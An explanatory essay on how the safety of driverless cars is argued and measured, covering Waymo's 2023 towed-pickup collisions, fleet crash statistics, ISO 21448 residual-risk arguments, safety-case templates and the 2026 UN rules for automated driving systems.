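Cars that run the same software can also fail together. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was in the central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane beside it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck kept driving after the first collision, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

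Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) states that neither car was carrying passengers, and attributes the collisions to the software incorrectly predicting the towed pickup's movement because of the persistent mismatch between the angles of the truck and the pickup. The error was in prediction rather than detection. In ISO 21448's terms, the angled pickup was the triggering condition, but the report doesn't describe the software in enough detail to show which kind of insufficiency it activated.

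A rough calculation shows that the assumption of independence fits poorly. Waymo's cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a driver by February 2024. Two such collisions in that distance average one per 5 million miles. If all 444 vehicles in the recall had been driving at 20 mph, they would have covered about 1,500 miles in ten minutes. The chance of a second, independent collision in that time would have been about 1 in 3,400. Once the same pickup was approaching another car with the same software, a second collision was far more likely.

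For a safety argument, the two collisions are closer to one observation than to two. The 444 vehicles were still useful as a test fleet because cars on different streets encounter different things, so a larger fleet encounters a rare tow truck sooner.

### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo began installing corrected software on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. The update fixed a known problem, but the miles driven before it were on software no longer in use.

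Vaicenavicius and colleagues take the strict position that if developers validate a vehicle by driving it on the road, they must in principle start again after changing almost any module. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle has less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without such a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet drives about two million miles a week. At that rate, the test would take almost three years with unchanged software, but Waymo says it updates its software rapidly and regularly.

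Most of the code usually stays the same between releases, so discarding all earlier evidence would be wasteful. Developers could count the old hours at a reduced weight. Suppose they need 30 million hours and the previous release drove 20 million without an event. If they count half of these, they need another 20 million, and if they count 90%, they need only 12 million. But they have no way to measure the right weight, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can greatly alter its behaviour.

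Manufacturers commonly run a more direct check by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software and comparing its output with the old software's. If the new detector misses a cyclist whom the old one found, they learn of it before release. Betschinske and colleagues think this can make a separate road test after each software change unnecessary during development, if the manufacturer has validated the replay. A new sensor or mounting position changes the data, so the full road test must be repeated.

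A replay cannot show how other people would have reacted to the new software. If the new version brakes earlier, the driver behind might also brake earlier, but in the recording that driver behaves as before. The result is also too favourable if the developers trained the new detector on the same recordings. They need to keep some drives out of training, and those drives become less independent each time the developers adjust the software after looking at them.

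### What fleet crash rates measure

Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million miles without a human driver in five US cities through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries (an 82% reduction) and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (95%).

These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. With only three serious crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimated reduction. If the crashes were independent, a 95% interval for that reduction would run from about 85% to 99%, ignoring any uncertainty in the human benchmark. This is still strong evidence that the cars had far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

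An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, supports the general direction. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. An average over several cities therefore depends on how much the fleet drives in each.

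The count also depends on what qualifies as a crash. Waymo must report to the federal government any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property, and Infobae puts the total at 797 reports in six months. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 automated-vehicle crashes and estimated that people would normally have reported only 22% of them to the police. They also relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily, since other companies do not have to publish theirs. David Harkey, the institute's president, thinks the current reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

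Critics quoted by Infobae object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Koopman warns that overall figures can play down unusual cases and minor incidents. For example, the two collisions with the towed pickup revealed a weakness in every car, but they would not appear in a count of injury crashes because nobody was hurt.

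All these rates describe the whole vehicle's record in traffic. They include crashes that another driver caused and leave out cases where the vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian who stepped back soon enough to avoid being hit. Waymo's 271 million miles also span several years of software releases, so they are not a test of the current version.

Developers cannot work out a detector's failure probability from such a record. Suppose one detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and 1 miss in 1,000 leads to an injury. Another misses 1 in 10,000, but 1 miss in 100 leads to an injury because its car drives faster. Both cars injure one pedestrian per million encounters. To tell the two detectors apart, developers would need to count the misses that hurt nobody, which crash reports do not include.

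## What does a residual-risk argument consist of when no probability can be shown?

Developers who cannot show how often their detector fails can still argue under ISO 21448 that the remaining risk is acceptable. Putze and colleagues examined the clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing triggering conditions and planning tests (Clauses 6, 7 and 9) and found that none requires developers to quantify risk. The binding sentences, those with "shall", are abstract and appear only in each clause's objectives. Civil aviation guidelines, by contrast, set numerical targets for every failure condition graded "major" or worse, and a catastrophic one must occur less than once in a billion hours.

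Putze and colleagues went through the requirements of ISO 21448 clause by clause and found that the standard permits qualitative acceptance criteria as well as quantitative ones. Burton reads it as requiring a quantitative criterion for each safety goal. The standard's definition of a validation target as a "value" gives Burton's reading some support, but the clause-by-clause review is better evidence.

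Most of the standard's examples of acceptance criteria involve numbers. A positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would. GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the existing one. Minimal endogenous mortality allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. Putze and colleagues treat all four as quantitative, but note that a criterion based on ALARP need not be a maximum probability of harm.

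The criterion developers choose determines how much they have to measure. To promise less than one serious injury in 100 million hours, they have to estimate the rate of serious injuries. If they instead promise to take every measure that is worth its cost, they can argue about measures such as a second camera or a heated lens cover one at a time. A team that cannot show a probability therefore has a reason to prefer the second promise, whether or not it protects people better.

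### The two-part test

Putze and colleagues report that, under Clause 7, the system's response to triggering conditions is acceptable only if the residual risk is lower than the acceptance criterion and the developers know of no scenario that could put particular road users at unreasonable risk.

A system can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the acceptance criterion works out at 5 dangerous misses per 100,000 pedestrians. One pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses 1 wheelchair user in 50 but only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. The average is

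$$0.001 \times 0.02 + 0.999 \times 10^{-5} \approx 3 \times 10^{-5},$$

or 3 per 100,000, which is within the criterion. Yet the detector is 2,000 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else.

Developers do not need a probability to find a scenario that fails the second condition. If the detector repeatedly misses a wheelchair user on a test track, they have found one, however rare wheelchair users are in traffic. But the condition covers only known scenarios, so how well it protects people depends on how thoroughly the team has searched. A team that never tested with a wheelchair would have nothing to report. The developers also have to judge for themselves how much risk to one group is unreasonable.

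### An argument for rain at night

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. As in other safety cases, developers divide a top claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. Each division also needs a side claim explaining why the narrower claims are enough to establish the wider one.

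Developers using the templates also write down their doubts, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the detector missed someone. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a test that may not resemble real traffic.

The following argument uses this pattern, but its evidence is invented. A company runs driverless cars at up to 30 km/h on lit town streets. Its top claim is that the risk of hitting a pedestrian in rain at night is acceptable.

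| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers know what makes the detector miss people on wet nights | An analysis that lists reflections from the road, drops on the lens, dark coats and umbrellas | The list may have gaps | Staff searched 200 hours of recordings from wet nights and found no other cause |
| In light and moderate rain, the detector reports people early enough for the car to stop | The car stopped in all 400 runs on a track with sprinklers and moving dummies | Sprinklers may not resemble real rain | Engineers compared the camera images with images from real rain |
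| The cars do not carry on in heavy rain | The car detected heavy rain and pulled over in all 50 trials | A cloudburst may come on too quickly | The car slows to 15 km/h as soon as the rain gets heavier |
| The company will notice if the detector does worse than expected | Staff count late detections after every wet night | The count omits people whom the software never registered | Staff also watch a random sample of the video |
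| Together, these four claims make the risk acceptable | None: **this step rests on judgement** | The claims may leave something out | Engineers from outside the team reviewed the argument |

The last row is the side claim. No calculation can show that an analysis, 450 successful trials and a monitoring plan make the risk acceptable, so somebody has to decide that the remaining doubts are small enough. Bloomfield and colleagues say that ways of calculating confidence in an argument are a research topic. In many situations, they say, engineers deal with the doubts until they judge them no longer significant, and may then express their confidence simply as "adequate".

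If the 400 runs are independent, the zero-failure rule puts the failure probability under these track conditions below about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. A detector that fails in 1 of every 200 encounters would still have about a 13% chance of passing all 400. In a car that meets 20 pedestrians an hour, that detector would fail about once in ten hours of rain at night. Many of these failures would hurt nobody, but the tests alone do not show that the tested detector is reliable enough, so the argument must also rely on judgement.

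Pulling over in heavy rain has its own risks. Another vehicle could hit the stopped car, and Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, also want developers to consider whether the car could get in the way of emergency services. The company would therefore have to add a claim about where its cars pull over.

### Numbers for some components, reasoning for the rest

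Most real safety cases combine quantitative evidence for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the others. According to Herd and colleagues, complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in current industrial practice.

The researchers organise this with contracts. Each component has a guarantee about its own behaviour, which applies only if certain assumptions hold. One component's guarantee can support the next component's assumption, and each contract can rest on a different type of argument. For the car in the rain, the contracts might look like this:

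| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain detection | The sensor is clean and working | The car drives only in light or moderate rain | Design analysis and 50 trials |
| Pedestrian detector | Rain is light or moderate | It reports a pedestrian at 25 metres or more, with a failure probability below 0.75% | 400 track runs |
| Planner and brakes | The detector reports the pedestrian at 25 metres or more | The car stops in time | Calculation of the stopping distance |

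The calculation is the firmest part. If the car takes half a second to react and can brake at only 3 m/s² on the wet road, it needs

$$8.3 \times 0.5 + \frac{8.3^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 16\ \text{metres}.$$

The detector's 0.75% applies only while rain detection meets its guarantee, and the company has a reasoned case for that guarantee but no useful rate. It cannot numerically combine 0.75% with a judgment of "adequate", so its conclusion about the whole car has to stay qualitative. Herd and colleagues leave linking contracts to future work.

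Burton explains that the detector needs more than a measured failure rate, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on the road and any measured rate is therefore an approximation. He adds targeted tests of the model's weaknesses, and evidence of how well other software catches the model's errors during operation. If the developers know that most misses on wet nights come from drops on the lens, and that a separate check detects a wet lens, they have some reason to expect fewer dangerous misses than the raw rate suggests. He has them repeat the testing and improvement until the argument is convincing. For many applications, he expects a convincing argument to be impossible unless the developers also restrict what the system does, as the company does in heavy rain.

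### Can anyone check or compare such arguments?

Suppose a second company applies to run cars in the same town. It did only 50 track runs but a more thorough analysis, and it also judges the risk in rain "adequate". A regulator has no obvious way to tell which company's cars are safer. Two experts could disagree about a single safety case, and neither could prove the other wrong by calculation. The people who judge the doubts insignificant may work for the company that wants to release the car. Putze and colleagues share some of this concern and think a safety case becomes much more rigorous if at least part of the validation is quantitative.

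Defenders of qualitative arguments can reply that written doubts give an outsider something to check. A reviewer reading the table might object that all the dummies were adult-sized. The company would then have to repeat the runs with child-sized dummies or withdraw part of its claim. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim. They also held two workshops where experts from Britain's defence ministry, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates.

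UL 4600 has two further safeguards that do not depend on the author's honesty about doubts. It requires an independent assessment, and its safety performance indicators can show after release that a claim was wrong. For example, if late detections on wet nights exceed the company's threshold, they contradict the claim that the detector is adequate, regardless of who made that judgment.

These replies address checking better than comparison. A reviewer can find a flaw in one company's argument without learning how its risk compares with the other's. Field indicators could allow a comparison if both companies counted the same thing in the same way, but the results would come only after the cars had driven among real pedestrians.

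Calculated probabilities are not automatically comparable either. Salay and colleagues' upper bound for their lidar detector would be about 16 times as high with an exact statistical interval instead of their approximate one. A regulator who received one bound of each kind could easily rank two detectors in the wrong order. With numbers, an engineer can more easily see how much an assumption matters by changing it and repeating the calculation, but somebody still has to judge which assumption is right.

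### Average risk and particular groups

Koopman and Widen regard a favourable average, or positive risk balance, as necessary but not sufficient, and use extreme cases to explain why. In one, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a less extreme case, which they quote from Noah Goodall, a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians bear a risk they did not have before.

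Comparing averages can also lead people to credit automated driving with a benefit that comes from another feature. Critics of Waymo's figures suspect this has happened with automatic emergency braking. In Koopman and Widen's example, a fleet with such braking has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers even though the automated driving itself makes each car more dangerous. A comparison with human drivers in equally modern cars would reveal this. A fleet that keeps to safe roads can also look far better than the average driver without driving any better. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest.

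The case for releasing automated cars on the basis of average risk is that waiting can lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves, in a 2017 report that Koopman and Widen discuss, argued for deployment once automated cars are 10% safer than human drivers. If human drivers cause 30,000 deaths a year in a country, replacing them all with cars that are 10% safer would prevent 3,000. Delaying that by a year to protect a group of 100 people would lead to many more deaths than it prevented. The ethics commission that advised the German government in 2017 also started from average risk. It considered licensing automated systems justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human driving, and held that technically unavoidable remaining risks can then be acceptable.

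Evidence about individual groups also takes longer to collect. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, showing a given miss rate for wheelchair users takes about 1,000 times as many pedestrian encounters in ordinary traffic as showing the same rate for pedestrians in general. A rule requiring statistical proof for every group could delay release almost indefinitely.

Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure the average in time either. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Even Waymo's 271 million miles would include only three or four deaths at the national rate, and a new company starts with no record. Early releases therefore rely on a predicted average, which is a less persuasive reason to accept a known danger to one group.

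An average can conceal large differences between driving situations. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and brightness changes to the camera images from 1,996 recorded drives and measured how far the path planned by an AI driving model departed from the correct one. On average, the error stayed within 15% of its normal value up to a noise level of 50. At intersections and stop signals, it stayed within that range up to 70, the highest level tested, but when the model had to edge around something to the right, it did so only up to 30.

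Situations that tolerated more noise did not always have milder failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj looked at cases in which the altered images also changed the model's explanation of its decision. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases had path changes in the two most severe of six bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping, even though lane keeping had the lower noise limit. The noise limits are uncertain because the one for edging to the right comes from seven recordings, and the 95% interval for lane keeping runs from 10 to 70. The severity bands measure changes in the planned path, not crashes. The experiment supports reporting results separately for each situation, but it does not establish a safe noise limit for any of them.

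The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when protecting a group would delay a benefit to everyone else. They have less reason to disagree when developers know of a danger and can remove it at reasonable cost, such as by retraining a detector that misses wheelchair users. Clause 7 allows for both concerns, since its first condition can limit average risk and its second limits the known risk to particular people. Koopman and Widen would also require that cars not drive negligently. Under US law, a driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot excuse the death by pointing to lives saved elsewhere, and they want the same standard for a computer that drives.

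### What approval rules ask for

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane until the driver has to take over. Putze and colleagues reported in 2023 that the regulation requires the auditors who assess these systems to be competent in ISO 21448. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which the company says meets the regulation, received approval for German roads in 2022.

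Germany's 2022 regulation on autonomous driving, the AFGBV, requires a safety assessment that follows the state of the art. Putze and colleagues report that complying with ISO 21448 is sufficient for this. If they are also right that ISO 21448 does not require numbers, a manufacturer could meet this requirement with a qualitative argument.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. They rely on a safety case rather than fixed test procedures, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the vehicles' performance after release.

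The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement they are a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the text listed by the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles. The United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to the 1958 agreement, voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement. Each country in the 1998 agreement then has to put them into effect through its own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

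As of October 2026, the new UN Regulation is expected to apply from January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, gave that date in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but it did not attribute that date to a named official.

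The benchmark of a competent and careful driver is more demanding than the average of all drivers, which includes people who are drunk or distracted, but it is still not a number. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes it as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. One manufacturer might compare its car with a model of an attentive driver's reactions, while another might show that its car follows good driving practice, such as slowing down in rain. The guidance does not treat either approach as better. The working party was due to receive a revised version at its mid-September 2026 session.

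Approval authorities will therefore have to judge safety cases that may be hard to compare. Their judgements will also matter abroad, because a vehicle approved in one country under the 1958 agreement can go on sale without further checks in the others that apply the regulation.
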